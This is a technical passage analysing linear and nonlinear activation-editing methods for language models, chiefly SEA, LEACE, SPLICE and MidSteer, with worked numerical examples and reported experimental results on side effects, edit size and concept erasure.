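That method works on the final vector. For edits in earlier layers, *FishBack* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) shows that a small edit e changes the output by a KL divergence of about ½eᵀGe. The matrix G combines how the final vector responds to a change in the edited layer with how the token probabilities respond to a change in the final vector. If G were a multiple of the identity matrix, small edits of equal length would change the output by about the same amount. In GPT-2 Small, G was far from this. Its effective rank, roughly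 the number of directions with a real influence on the output, was typically between 2% and 17% of the total, depending on the layer. The largest effect per unit of squared length was around ten million times the smallest.

The nearest point depends on how we measure distance. Take z = (7, −1) and the kept line along (−0.6, 0.8) from the earlier two-dimensional example. Ordinary projection gives (3, −4). If a squared change in the first entry affected the output four times as much as one in the second, the best point on the same line would be about (5.1, −6.8). This point is further from z in ordinary distance, but it would change the output by about a third less.

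Wang and colleagues measured how using ordinary distance affects side effects. They steered models towards verb forms such as "runs" instead of "run", raised the probability of the new form to the same level with each method, and compared the changes among all the other tokens. Using ordinary distance, which means replacing G with the identity matrix, increased these side effects by a median factor of 1.30 in GPT-2 Small. At early and middle layers, the factor was 1.79 in Llama-3-8B and 2.45 in Qwen3-8B. At the deepest layers tested in the two larger models, about three quarters of the way up, the difference was no longer significant. Ordinary distance may therefore approximate side effects reasonably well for SEA's bias edit, which changes only the top 3 layers, but less well for the truthfulness edit, which extends down to the middle layers.

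The length of an edit gives some indication of how much the output will change. Entesari and colleagues compared five ways of steering a model with 1.2 billion parameters on 100 prompts, and ranking them by edit length gives the same order as ranking them by output change, measured as KL divergence. But the two were far from proportional. Their own method, which penalises a local approximation of the KL divergence, made edits 28% shorter than steering with no penalty, and its KL divergence was 71% lower. Another method's edits were 5.5 times as long as those of unpenalised steering, but its KL divergence was less than twice as high.

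This last sense of "minimal" would be difficult to apply to SEA. An edit against false answers is supposed to change the output, so only the unintended changes should count against it. Park and colleagues and Wang and colleagues can separate intended from unintended changes because their concepts consist of word pairs such as "run" and "runs", and the rest of the vocabulary should stay the same. No list of tokens can identify a hallucination, because the same word can be true after one question and false after another. Someone would therefore first have to decide which changes to the output were intended.

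## Edits that remove the same covariance with less change

An orthogonal projection is usually not the smallest edit that removes a given covariance, even when we measure change by ordinary distance. Belrose and colleagues proved this for covariance with a label when they derived LEACE (least-squares concept erasure), which makes the smallest change after which no linear classifier can recover the label from the activations. Several later methods take the same approach with other goals, and each finds the smallest change that meets a chosen condition on the edited activations.

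### What zero covariance guarantees

Suppose every activation x has a label z, such as toxic or harmless, in the one-hot form that SAL uses. The activations linearly guard the label if no linear predictor has a lower average loss than the best constant guess. This must hold for every convex loss, including squared error and the cross-entropy that language models minimise in training.

Belrose and colleagues prove that linear guardedness is equivalent to each of two conditions that are easier to check:

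- All classes have the same average activation.
- Every entry of the activation has zero covariance with every entry of the label.

These conditions are equivalent. With one-hot labels, the covariance between an activation entry and a class label is the fraction of examples in that class times the difference between the entry's class mean and its overall mean.

If every class has the same average activation, no linear predictor can beat the best constant guess under a convex loss. By Jensen's inequality, replacing each activation with its class average can't raise a linear predictor's average loss. When the averages are equal, the predictor then gets the same input every time and makes a constant guess, so it did no better than that on the original activations. If the averages differ, some linear predictor beats the best constant guess on cross-entropy.

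An affine edit multiplies the activation by a matrix P and adds a fixed vector b. Its result has covariance PΣ_XZ with the label, where Σ_XZ is the cross-covariance matrix of activations and labels. The edit achieves linear guardedness exactly when

PΣ_XZ = 0.

This condition requires P to remove every linear combination of the columns of Σ_XZ, but it doesn't restrict where the edited activations end up. SAL meets the condition if it removes every direction with a nonzero singular value, but many other matrices also meet it.

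### How LEACE edits an activation

LEACE has the smallest edit size of all affine edits that meet the condition. Its formula is

r(x) = x − W⁺ΠW(x − μ).

Here μ is the average activation and W is the whitening matrix, which is the inverse square root of the activations' covariance matrix Σ. W⁺ reverses the whitening, and Π is the orthogonal projection onto the columns of WΣ_XZ. The edit has three steps:

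1. Whiten: subtract the average and multiply by W. The activations now vary equally in every direction.
2. Project: find the part of the whitened activation that lies along the directions that co-vary with the label.
3. Unwhiten: multiply this part by W⁺ to return it to the original space, then subtract it from x.

Belrose and colleagues give an example with four points. The label z and the first entry of x are each independently 1 or −1, and the second entry of x is their sum.

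| Label z | Original x | After orthogonal projection | After LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 2) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| −1 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| 1 | (−1, 0) | (−1, 0) | (−1, −1) |
| −1 | (−1, −2) | (−1, 0) | (−1, −1) |

Only the second entry co-varies with the label, so the orthogonal projection sets it to zero. This moves the points by squared distances of 4, 0, 0 and 4, which average to an edit size of 2. LEACE moves every point by a distance of 1, so its edit size is 1. After either edit, the points no longer show which label they had.

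The covariance matrix Σ has first row (1, 1) and second row (1, 2), and Σ_XZ is (0, 1). Whitening turns the first point, (1, 2), into (1, 3)/√5 and the label direction into (−1, 2)/√5. The point's component along that direction is 1. Removing it leaves (2, 1)/√5, and unwhitening gives (1, 1).

LEACE also avoids the orthogonal projection's dependence on how we measure distance. Belrose and colleagues prove that its formula minimises the mean squared change for every distance that comes from an inner product, including those that give some directions more weight. The KL divergence from a small edit e is about ½eᵀGe, where G is a matrix. LEACE would minimise this approximation too if G were the same for every activation, but in a real model G differs between activations.

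### Why LEACE needs a smaller edit

The four-point example refutes part of the argument that SEA makes a minimal edit. An orthogonal projection does move each activation to the nearest point in the kept subspace, but an edit can remove the covariance without moving the activations into that subspace.

A single numerical label shows where the saving comes from. Write c for Σ_XZ, which is then just one column, and assume that the activations and the label average zero. SAL and LEACE both have the form

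r(x) = x − c · ẑ/Var(ẑ),

where ẑ is an estimate of the label from the activation, made by least-squares regression. Both edits move activations along c, and they differ only in how they estimate the label. SAL uses only the component of x along c, whereas LEACE uses every entry. The edit size is ‖c‖²/Var(ẑ), so a better estimate gives a smaller edit. In the four-point example, the second entry alone explains half of the label's variance, which gives SAL an edit size of 1/0.5 = 2. The two entries together explain all of it, which gives LEACE an edit size of 1.

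EleutherAI, a research group that helped develop LEACE, derived a free-form version that replaces the linear estimate with the best estimate of any kind, the average label given the activation, and an oracle version that uses the true label. The same formula covers both versions. The table shows the edit sizes for made-up shares of explained variance, with ‖c‖² and the label's variance both equal to 1.

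| Edit | How it estimates the label | Label variance explained | Edit size |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAL | Linear, from the component along c | 20% | 5 |
| LEACE | Linear, from all entries | 50% | 2 |
| Free-form LEACE | Any function of the activation | 80% | 1.25 |
| Oracle LEACE | Uses the true label | 100% | 1 |

The two smaller edits are harder to use. One requires the average label given an activation, which EleutherAI notes is difficult to estimate in high dimensions. It suggests training a neural network to do this. The other, the oracle version, needs the label at run time, so using it against false answers would require knowing in advance which answers will be false. In EleutherAI's preliminary experiments, networks trained from scratch on oracle-edited data often extracted the label better than networks trained on the original data. This can happen because the oracle edit depends on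 the label and can leave nonlinear traces of it in the data. Ordinary LEACE uses only the activation, so it can't add information about the label.

A smaller edit also leaves more of the variation in the activations. After LEACE, the second entry in the four-point example still varies between 1 and −1, although it no longer depends on the label. If later layers produce the unwanted behaviour whenever that entry is large, the orthogonal projection would prevent it but LEACE would not. Linear guardedness means only that a linear classifier can't use the activations to predict the label, and the behaviour may depend on something else in them.

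### Erasing parts of speech at every layer

Belrose and colleagues compared LEACE and SAL by removing part-of-speech information from seven language models. They tagged tokens with the spaCy software library, fitted the edits on about 4.2 million tokens and measured the loss on another 4.2 million. They edited the input to every transformer block in order, fitting each edit to activations that the earlier edits had already changed. SEA instead fits all its projections to the unedited model, and Belrose and colleagues warn that fitting layers independently may fail to erase a concept fully.

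The loss is in bits per byte, the average number of bits the model uses to encode each byte of text, so lower is better. The control was to erase a random subspace with the same number of dimensions.

| Edit | LLaMA 7B | Pythia 12B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.69 | 0.62 |
| Random subspace | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| LEACE | 1.73 | 3.20 |
| SAL | 3.24 | 4.69 |
| Word-frequency baseline (no language model) | 2.90 | 2.66 |

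SAL gave a higher loss than LEACE in all seven models, by 0.6 to 1.5 bits. With SAL, LLaMA 7B did worse than a baseline that ignores context and predicts tokens only from how common they are. Both edits removed all the linear information about parts of speech, so Belrose and colleagues attribute SAL's extra loss to damage to other features.

This is good evidence that where the activations end up matters in a real model. However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the oblique projection, because the tested version of SAL also lacked LEACE's correction for the average activation, so it would also have removed part of that average. Even LEACE raised LLaMA 7B's loss to two and a half times the original and left Pythia 12B worse than the baseline. Some of this increase is expected, because a model needs information about parts of speech to predict text.

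### When LEACE makes activations larger

An advantage of orthogonal projections is that they never make an activation longer. LEACE can, as when it moves (1, 0) to (1, 1) in the four-point example. In early experiments on erasing parts of speech, Belrose and colleagues found that LEACE, unlike SAL, made activations diverge at specific layers of some models, until the output was no longer a valid number.

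Their correction compares the total variance of the activations before and after LEACE. If it has grown, they replace the LEACE matrix P with a mixture

P′ = αP + (1 − α)Q,

where Q is SAL's projection and α is set so that the total variance matches the original. The mixture still achieves linear guardedness, because both P and Q send Σ_XZ to zero. Its edit size is no larger than SAL's. In practice, this stopped the divergence.

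With exact arithmetic, LEACE cannot increase the total variance of the data it was fitted on, because the covariance matrix after the edit is Σ^½(I − Π)Σ^½, whose trace is at most that of Σ. In the four-point example, the total variance falls from 3 to 2 even though two points move further from the origin. The divergence therefore probably came from numerical errors, or from activations unlike those in the fitting data. Whitening divides by the spread in each direction, so where the spread is close to zero, a small error in the estimate can become a large error in the edit. SAL and SEA do not whiten, which makes them less precise but more robust.

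### Steering away from a behaviour

LEACE erases a whole label rather than suppressing one of its values, because it moves the average of every class to the overall average. If half of the activations are toxic and half harmless, the harmless average moves halfway towards the toxic average. This helps explain why Singh and colleagues warn that erasing toxicity could increase it.

They derive an edit that changes only the toxic activations. The condition is that the toxic and harmless averages must match after the edit, and the smallest affine change that achieves this is to add

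μ_harmless − μ_toxic

to every toxic activation. This is an ordinary steering vector, so the result gives a mathematical justification for a method that people already used. If the averages are a distance D apart and the classes are equally common, the edit size is D²/2. The oracle version of LEACE moves both classes halfway, which costs only D²/4, but it changes the harmless activations as well. Steering only the toxic ones requires some way to recognise them at run time.

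Two groups with the same average can still differ in spread, so a nonlinear classifier may be able to tell them apart. Singh and colleagues therefore derive a second edit that matches both the averages and the covariance matrices. Suppose each activation has a single entry, with average 5 and variance 4 in the toxic group and average 0 and variance 1 in the harmless group. Matching only the averages subtracts 5 from each toxic value, while matching the variances too maps x to (x − 5)/2. The mean squared change to the toxic activations rises only from 25 to 26. If both groups follow normal distributions, the second edit also has the smallest mean squared change of any map that turns the toxic distribution into the harmless one.

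*MidSteer* (Gaintseva, Stepanov et al., 2026) extends LEACE to replace one concept with another. It first shows that projecting out the difference between class averages is a special case of LEACE, for activations that have mean zero and are already white. An edit called LEACE-Switch doubles the amount that LEACE subtracts, which reverses the sign of the covariance with the label instead of removing it. This swaps the concepts in both directions. In the image generator SDXL, a switch from horses to motorcycles also damaged pictures of motorcycles, whose motorcycle score fell from 70.7 to 53.3.

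MidSteer works in one direction. If z₁ labels the source concept and z₂ the target concept, its condition is

Cov(f(x), z₁) = Cov(x, z₂).

After the edit, examples of the source concept co-vary with the activations as examples of the target concept did before. The smallest affine edit that achieves this is

f(x) = x + W⁺(C₂ − C₁)C₁⁺W(x − μ),

where C₁ and C₂ are the whitened covariances with z₁ and z₂. If the target label never varies, C₂ is zero and the formula becomes LEACE. In the horse test, MidSteer left the score for motorcycle pictures at 70.7.

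Gaintseva and colleagues also tried to switch Llama-2-7B-chat from toxicity to helpfulness by editing the output of every attention layer. They estimated Σ from 50,000 samples and the covariances with the concepts from 1,000. To provoke toxic text, they used prompts from RealToxicityPrompts with a toxicity score of at least 0.5. Automatic classifiers scored the toxicity and helpfulness of the output, and a second language model rated from 0 to 10 how well the edited model could still write about four unrelated concepts, such as sarcasm and mathematics. The last column below measures how similar the edited model's answers to MMLU questions were to the unedited model's, not how many were correct.

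| Edit, with strength | Toxicity | Helpfulness | Unrelated concepts | Similarity on MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.371 | 0.117 | 8.46 | 1.00 |
| Ordinary steering, 5 | 0.380 | 0.029 | 3.11 | 0.90 |
| LEACE-Switch, 5 | 0.346 | 0.116 | 8.47 | 0.95 |
| MidSteer, 3 | 0.309 | 0.117 | 8.50 | 0.95 |
| MidSteer, 5 | 0.281 | 0.117 | 8.48 | 0.94 |

MidSteer cut toxicity by about a quarter at strength 5 without reducing helpfulness or the scores on unrelated concepts. But it didn't increase helpfulness, which was the target of the switch. The theorem doesn't cover these settings, because MidSteer meets its condition at strength 1 and a strength of 5 makes the intended change five times as large. The result is therefore better evidence for the edit's direction than for the claim that its size is minimal.

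### Protecting a task

None of these conditions mentions the abilities that the model should keep. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, add a second requirement to LEACE's. Their method, SPLICE, must remove all covariance with the unwanted label z and leave the covariance with a chosen task label y exactly as it was:

PΣ_XZ = 0 and PΣ_XY = Σ_XY.

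SPLICE is the smallest edit that meets both requirements. In the four-point example, suppose the task is to predict the original second entry, so y equals that entry and its covariance with x is (1, 2). LEACE reduces this covariance to (1, 1). SPLICE keeps it at (1, 2) by replacing the second entry with twice the first, which raises the edit size from 1 to 2. The required edit grows as the task and the unwanted label become harder to separate, and if they share the same direction after whitening, no edit can meet both requirements.

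Holstege and colleagues also prove that SAL, LEACE and SPLICE lead to the same predictions if a linear classifier is retrained on the edited activations without regularisation (a penalty on large weights). This is because the three methods remove the same directions, and the classifier can adapt to wherever they move the activations. A language model edited at run time can't adapt in this way, so it matters where the edit moves its activations.

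Retraining the classifier can also undo some of the benefit. In a test by Belrose and colleagues, LEACE removed gender from BERT's vectors for short biographies. Without retraining, a profession classifier's accuracy fell from 79.3% to 77.3%, and the gap between how often it correctly classified men and women in the same profession fell from 0.198 to 0.084. Retraining it raised accuracy to 78.1% but widened the gap to 0.158.

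Holstege and colleagues compared SPLICE with SAL and LEACE in both situations, retraining classifiers with regularisation on the same kind of biographies and editing the last layer of language models without retraining. SPLICE outperformed both on the biographies and on WinoBias, a test of gender stereotypes about occupations. They conclude that it can remove stereotypes while keeping related facts. However, SPLICE protects only the covariance with the task labels, which someone has to choose.

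### Ranking directions by relative spread

Choosing different directions can also limit damage. *Forgetting by Rewriting* (Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues, 2026) does this for machine unlearning, which aims to make a trained model forget part of its training data. At one layer, its projection edit finds the k directions along which the activations for the forgotten and kept data are furthest apart, relative to the spread of the kept data. It then changes the layer's weights to remove those directions.

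Suppose the two groups differ by 4 along a direction where the kept data have a standard deviation of 8, and by 2 along another where the standard deviation is 0.5. The relative differences are 0.5 and 4, so the edit removes the second direction first. This changes the kept activations little, because they hardly vary along that direction. In the earlier example with geography and biology prompts, SEA's ranking put the topic first. If we treat the neutral activations as kept data and the negative ones as forgotten data, the relative ranking puts the hallucination entry first, because the two groups differ by five standard deviations in that entry and have the same distribution of topics.

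Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove that no other k directions remove more of the forgotten data's extra signal at that layer. They also show that a linear classifier can then explain at most a fraction t/(1 + t) of the variance in group membership, where t measures the remaining gap between the two groups' averages. This limit is 20% when t = 0.25 and zero when no gap remains.

They warn that the guarantee covers only the edited layer, and that the edit picks up only noise if the forgotten examples are a random sample that does not differ systematically from the rest. In that case, removing at least as many directions as there are forgotten examples makes those examples stand out. The proof requires the exact spread of the kept data, so the bound does not formally apply to the edits they used in practice, which add a small regularising term for numerical stability.

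Their experiment on an image classifier shows why the first warning matters. They trained the classifier with a backdoor, so that a hidden trigger in an image makes it give the attacker's chosen answer. When 10% of the poisoned images were known, editing one layer reduced the attack's success rate to 1.5–7.8%, while retraining on the remaining data left it at 76–100%. But the trigger was still present in earlier layers, and the attack returned after one to ten further training steps.

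Erased information can also return within an unchanged model. *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model* (2026) used LEACE to erase a measure of an object's spatial extent after one block. By the end of the next attention module, a linear predictor could recover it almost as well as without the edit. The researchers fitted LEACE to activations averaged over all tokens, so LEACE's guarantee did not cover individual tokens, and attention could combine what remained in them. SEA has a similar mismatch because it fits its projections to last tokens but applies them to every token.

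Nonlinear information can remain even at the edited layer. In *MANCE*, Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026) erased sycophancy, gender and safety labels from 13 language models, then trained a small neural network to recover them. After erasure with LEACE, the network's accuracy was on average about 18.6 percentage points above always guessing the most common class. Results differed widely between concepts, and linear methods were already enough for sycophancy.

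Their own method repeatedly moves each activation to make the label harder for a nonlinear classifier to read, but only along directions in which similar natural activations vary. When they allowed a loss of up to 3 points on a related task, the best version, which starts with LEACE, left no measurable information on average and met that limit in 37 of 39 tests. A version with steps of similar size but no restriction on direction left 9.8 points and met the limit in only 30 tests. So the direction of an edit affected the damage even when the steps were about the same size.

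### Why LEACE's theorem does not carry over to SEA

LEACE's theorem concerns labels, so it does not transfer unchanged to SEA, which removes covariance between neutral and negative activations. The negative activation h⁻ can take the place of the label, because Belrose and colleagues' formula also works for continuous values. But the theorem then guarantees only that no linear formula can predict h⁻ from the edited activation with lower squared error than always guessing the average of h⁻.

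Removing all the covariance with h⁻ does not guarantee that a model will stop giving false or biased answers. In the geography and biology example, the hallucination entry had zero covariance with everything, so an edit that did this could leave the tendency to hallucinate unchanged.

Removing all the covariance would also destroy too much. LEACE only has to remove one dimension for a label with two classes, but the cross-covariance matrix of two sets of activations can have full rank. The matrix Ω from the first toy example has singular values of 15 and 5, so the only P with PΩ = 0 is the zero matrix, which would replace every activation with the average. With 2,000 demonstrations, LLaMA-2-7B's matrix can't have full rank, but removing all the measured covariance would still typically move every recorded neutral activation to the average.

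SEA avoids this by removing only the strongest k directions. An oblique projection could remove the same k directions with the smallest possible change, but it would usually leave more covariance behind. It replaces the components along those directions with predictions from the kept ones, and these predictions can themselves co-vary with h⁻.

For example, suppose the neutral activations are the four points from LEACE's example, and their covariance with h⁻ has a singular value of 1 along the first entry and 3 along the second. Projecting out the second entry orthogonally removes 9 of the total squared covariance of 10, with an edit size of 2. The oblique projection copies the first entry, and its covariance with h⁻, into the second, so it removes only 8, with an edit size of 1. Which is better depends on how much the extra covariance matters, which LEACE's theorem doesn't determine.

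Tello Ayala, Perlis and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Canonical Component Removal Beyond Expert Views*, deal with the full-rank problem in another setting. They compare a network's vector for raw medical data, such as a scan, with its vector for the features that doctors normally use. Their method whitens both sets of vectors before computing the SVD, so the singular values are correlations between 0 and 1. It then removes only the directions whose correlation reaches a chosen threshold.

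In their toy example, four features have correlations of 1, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.3 between the two sets. Exact erasure discards all four. With a threshold between 0.3 and 0.7, their method removes the first two features and keeps the others. Unlike SEA's ranking, this ranking by correlation doesn't depend on scale.

Applying the same idea to SEA would require much more data or strong regularisation. With 2,000 pairs of activations in 4,096 dimensions, there are fewer examples than dimensions, so a linear formula can fit the examples perfectly. Whitening without regularisation would then typically make every measured correlation equal to 1, and the ranking would contain no information. Tello Ayala and colleagues add a regularising term to both covariance matrices to make the estimates more stable. Ordinary text could supply many more neutral activations for SEA, but the negative ones have to come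 from examples of the unwanted behaviour.

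## How the full method merges two projections and rescales the result

SEA applies a negative and a positive projection to the same activation, adds the two results and rescales the sum. The nearest-point proof and the edit sizes worked out so far leave out the positive projection, the addition and the rescaling, which greatly change the edit.

### The positive projection

The positive projection keeps the directions that co-vary most with good answers. SEA computes it in the same way as the negative one, but from the positive activation h⁺:

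Ω⁺ = (1/n) Σ h(h⁺)ᵀ.

It then keeps only the top directions of this matrix, up to the threshold K. This projection is P⁺, and the negative one is P⁻.

The same K has opposite effects on the two projections. In the earlier illustration where each singular value was nine tenths of the one before, K = 99.8% selected 30 directions. P⁻ would remove those 30 and keep the other 4,066, while P⁺ would keep only its own 30. Used alone, P⁺ would discard most of what the layer computes. When Qiu and colleagues tried each projection alone, both did worse on TruthfulQA than no edit. They suggest that each makes up for information the other loses.

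### Which directions survive the sum

A projection maps a direction u to itself if it keeps u, and to zero if it drops u. So (P⁺ + P⁻)u is 2u if both projections keep u, u if only one does, and 0 if neither does.

| Co-varies strongly with good answers | Co-varies strongly with bad answers | Projections that keep it | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Both | 2 |
| Yes | Yes | Positive only | 1 |
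| No | No | Negative only | 1 |
| No | Yes | Neither | 0 |

A direction that co-varies strongly with both good and bad answers gets half the weight of one that co-varies only with good answers. The merged edit therefore weakens the first direction relative to the second, whereas the negative projection alone would remove it.

Most directions have weight 1 because they co-vary little with either kind of answer. They always include every direction perpendicular to all the recorded neutral activations. With 2,000 demonstrations, there are at least 2,096 such directions in LLaMA-2-7B.

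Another way to write the sum makes the comparison between good and bad answers explicit. Let R be the projection onto the directions that P⁻ removes, so that P⁻z = z − Rz. Then

P⁺z + P⁻z = z + P⁺z − Rz.

The sum is the original activation, plus its part along the top positive directions, minus its part along the top negative ones. If both sets of answers give the same top directions, the two changes cancel and the activation doesn't change.

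Adding the two projections largely resolves the earlier worry that the negative projection would erase whatever good and bad answers share. In the example with geography and biology prompts, the negative activations were (4, 5) and (−4, 5), and the projection erased the topic. Suppose the positive activations are (4, −5) and (−4, −5). The topic then ranks first in both matrices, so P⁺ keeps the topic and P⁻ keeps the hallucination entry. The two results add up to the original activation, so the topic survives, but the edit still does nothing about hallucination. If the activations are uncentred, their average should survive for the same reason, because it will tend to dominate both matrices.

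In one test, Qiu and colleagues swapped the two matrices, which gives z − P⁺z + Rz. Before rescaling, this changes z by the same amount as the normal edit, but in the opposite direction. The test was therefore a fair check of whether the difference between the two sets of directions matters, but not of either set alone.

In a real model, the two SVDs give different directions, usually at an angle to each other, so the weights can fall anywhere between 0 and 2. For example, if each projection keeps a single line in a plane and the lines are 60 degrees apart, the sum has weight 1.5 along the line halfway between them and 0.5 perpendicular to it.

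A later adaptation of SEA merges the projections more gently. *Spectral Attention Steering for Prompt Highlighting*, which shares an author with SEA, edits an attention key k as

k′ = k + (g⁺P⁺k + g⁻P⁻k)/2,

where g⁺ and g⁻ are adjustable strengths. The original key is always part of the result, so no direction can disappear. In one experiment the strengths were 0.2 and 0.1, which gives weights of 1.15 for directions that both projections keep and 1 for those that neither keeps, compared with SEA's 2 and 0. The method doesn't rescale the result.

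### Rescaling each coordinate

Adding two projections can change the length of an activation, and later layers may depend on that length. *Householder Pseudo-Rotation* (2024) describes a similar problem for steering vectors, where a large added vector can drastically change the normally consistent lengths of a layer's activations. The paper therefore treats length and direction separately.

SEA restores the size of each coordinate, meaning each of the 4,096 entries, separately. Write s for the sum P⁺z + P⁻z, and let t run over the tokens of the prompt and completion. The edited value of coordinate i at token t is

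sᵢ(t) · √(Σ zᵢ(t)²) / √(Σ sᵢ(t)²),

where both sums run over all the tokens. Each coordinate gets its own factor, which is the same at every token.

Suppose two tokens have activations z₁ = (3, 1) and z₂ = (1, 2), the positive projection keeps everything, and the negative projection removes the direction (1, 1)/√2.

| Step | Token 1 | Token 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Original activation | (3, 1) | (1, 2) |
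| Positive projection | (3, 1) | (1, 2) |
| Negative projection | (1, −1) | (−0.5, 0.5) |
| Sum | (4, 0) | (0.5, 2.5) |
| After rescaling | (3.14, 0) | (0.39, 2.24) |

The first coordinate had a size of √(3² + 1²) = 3.16 over the two tokens, and its size in the sum is √(4² + 0.5²) = 4.03, so its factor is 3.16/4.03 = 0.78. The factor for the second coordinate is 2.24/2.5 = 0.89.

The direction that the negative projection was meant to remove shrinks only to about 78% of its original size in the first token and 88% in the second, while the perpendicular direction grows by 57% and 84%. So the edit works mostly by amplifying other directions.

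Rescaling can also undo the edit entirely, because the edit has an effect only to the extent that it mixes coordinates. Suppose every direction lies along a coordinate axis, as in the earlier three-dimensional example. The sum then multiplies each coordinate by its weight, and rescaling divides it by the same weight, so a coordinate with a weight of 1 or 2 returns to its original value. If the weight is 0, the formula divides zero by zero.

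Directions in real models are unlikely to line up exactly with the axes, but a few coordinates with large values can bring them close to one. In the earlier uncentred example, the top direction was about (0.997, 0.079), and removing it changed the activations by a mean square of about 112. If we treat those four activations as tokens of one text and add a positive projection that keeps everything, the full method changes them by only about 0.25.

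Qiu and colleagues found that averaging the two projected vectors, instead of rescaling, lowered the TruthfulQA score. They suggest that averaging might disrupt the correlation between activations. This can't mean the correlation between coordinates across the tokens of a text, because the two versions differ only by a positive constant factor on each coordinate, which doesn't change correlations. A simpler explanation is that averaging shrinks the MLP's contribution to the residual stream in every edited layer, because most directions have weight 1 and averaging halves it.

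Rescaling the whole vector by one number would also restore its size. *Contrastive Prompting Enhances Sentence Embeddings in LLMs through Inference-Time Steering* (2025) does this with the vectors inside an attention module, so that the next matrix receives inputs similar to its usual ones. A single factor changes only the length of the edited vector, while SEA's separate factors also change its direction.

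### Rescaling while the model writes

SEA's factors depend on the whole text, so the factor applied to an early token depends on later tokens. On a multiple-choice test, where each candidate answer is already complete, the same prompt therefore gets slightly different activations depending on the answer that follows it. This doesn't happen in the unedited model.

When the model writes an answer, the later tokens don't exist yet, and software usually saves time by processing only the newest token at each step. If it computed the factors from that token alone, each coordinate would return to its original size, and the edit could change only signs. The second token in the example would go from (0.5, 2.5) back to (1, 2). Qiu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) call the merging option "l2_norm" in the sample command in *sea-llm*, the code repository for SEA, but their instructions don't specify which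 tokens the norm covers. Results on multiple-choice tests may therefore not carry over to written answers.

### What remains of the minimal-edit claim

The nearest-point proof applies to each projection separately but not to the merged and rescaled result. In the two-token example, the nearest point to (3, 1) in the least-covarying subspace is (1, −1). The full method gives (3.14, 0), which is outside that subspace.

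The full method's result is closer to the original, though, with an edit size of 0.72 in this example, compared with 6.25 for the negative projection alone. The difference comes mainly from leaving most of the targeted component in place. The earlier estimate that a threshold of 99.8% could remove 96% of the neutral variance also applies only to the negative projection alone. If the same directions rank highest for good answers, the positive projection puts that variance back.

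Like the positive projection, rescaling moves the result out of the subspace. Suppose that both projections keep only the direction (1, −1)/√2. The sums are then (2, −2) and (−1, 1), which have no targeted component. Rescaling turns them into (2.83, −2) and (−1.41, 1). This brings back 21% of the targeted component in the first token. In the second, the component returns with its sign reversed, at 14% of its original size. Rescaling each vector by a single number would have kept both in the subspace.

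Rescaling finds the values closest to the sum among all those with the original coordinate sizes. But a minimal edit should stay close to the original activation, which already has the right sizes, so under that criterion the best choice would be no edit. The full method may still make small edits in practice, but the proof doesn't guarantee it, so someone would have to measure them.

### Editing in a nonlinear feature space

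The method so far can act only on straight directions. Qiu and colleagues suspected that no straight boundary divides biased from unbiased answers, so they added a nonlinear version, Φ-SEA, which works in four steps:

1. Apply a feature function φ to every entry of the recorded activations.
2. Compute the two cross-covariance matrices and their projections from these features.
3. At run time, apply φ to the MLP output and project the resulting features.
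4. Apply an approximate inverse of φ to return the edited features to the original activation space.

They tested three feature functions, where α is an adjustable constant:

| Function | Formula for an entry z | Possible values |
|---|---|---|
| Squared-exponential | exp(−z²/(2α²)) | Above 0, up to 1 |
| Tanh | (eᶻ − e⁻ᶻ)/(eᶻ + e⁻ᶻ) | Between −1 and 1 |
| ELU | z if z ≥ 0, otherwise α(eᶻ − 1) | Above −α |

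The squared-exponential function is a bell curve, so its value depends on how close an entry is to zero but not on the entry's sign. It can therefore reveal relationships that the covariance of the entries themselves misses. Suppose a neutral entry takes the values 2, −2, 0 and 0 on four prompts, and the matching negative entry takes 3, 3, 1 and 1. The negative entry is larger when the neutral one is far from zero in either direction, but their covariance is 0. With α = 1, the covariance of their features is 0.13, so an edit in feature space could act on the relationship.

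Each function works on one entry at a time, so 4,096 entries give 4,096 features. No feature combines two entries, for instance by multiplying them, so the edit could miss a behaviour that depends on such a combination. The covariance formula also assumes that the features average zero, but squared-exponential features are always positive, so they meet this assumption only if they are centred first.

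The nearest-point result now holds only in feature space, so a small edit there can be a large one in the original space. For example, moving a tanh feature from 0 to 0.01 moves the activation by 0.01, but moving it from 0.98 to 0.99 moves the activation by 0.35.

### What the approximate inverse loses

The last step changes activations even when the projections do nothing. For the squared-exponential function, Qiu and colleagues give the inverse as

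−2α² log(max{y, ε}),

where y is the feature and ε is a tiny positive number that prevents taking the logarithm of zero or a negative number. With α = 1, an entry of 3 has the feature exp(−4.5) ≈ 0.011, and the formula turns this back into 9. An entry of −3 has the same feature, so it also comes back as 9.

The sign is lost because the bell curve is symmetric, so no inverse could recover it. The size is also wrong because the formula as printed returns z². Taking the square root would give the correct size.

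If coordinate rescaling follows the inverse, it corrects only part of this. Suppose one coordinate has the values 3 and −1 over two tokens. With no projection, the inverse returns 9 and 1, and rescaling turns these into 3.14 and 0.35. The larger value is nearly right, but the smaller one has the wrong sign and only about a third of its original size.

Tanh has an exact inverse only for features between −1 and 1. A projection can push a feature outside this range, and the approximate inverse then clips it to the nearest allowed value before inverting. With ε = 0.001, features of 1.2 and 1.5 would both become 0.999, which inverts to 3.8. ELU leaves positive entries unchanged, so inverting it loses less information, though very negative features still need clipping.

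These changes are unrelated to bias. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that the inverse loses information, and attribute the nonlinear version's poorer results on unrelated tasks to this loss. For LLaMA-2-7B, they applied the squared-exponential and tanh versions to the top 2 layers and the ELU version to the top 6, so the loss occurs in far fewer layers than the 21 edited for truthfulness. But it affects every token in those layers and makes the effect of the projection harder to isolate. Applying the feature function and its inverse without the projection would be a useful control.

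The pre-image problem is the difficulty of finding an activation that matches a set of edited features. In *Kernelized Concept Erasure*, Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues (2022) trained a small neural network to solve it instead of using a formula. They erased gender from GloVe word vectors in several nonlinear feature spaces, and the network produced ordinary vectors with the same information removed. This changed little else in the vectors, whose agreement with human ratings of word similarity went from 0.400 to between 0.387 and 0.396. A learned inverse might therefore reduce the damage in SEA, though it would require some training.

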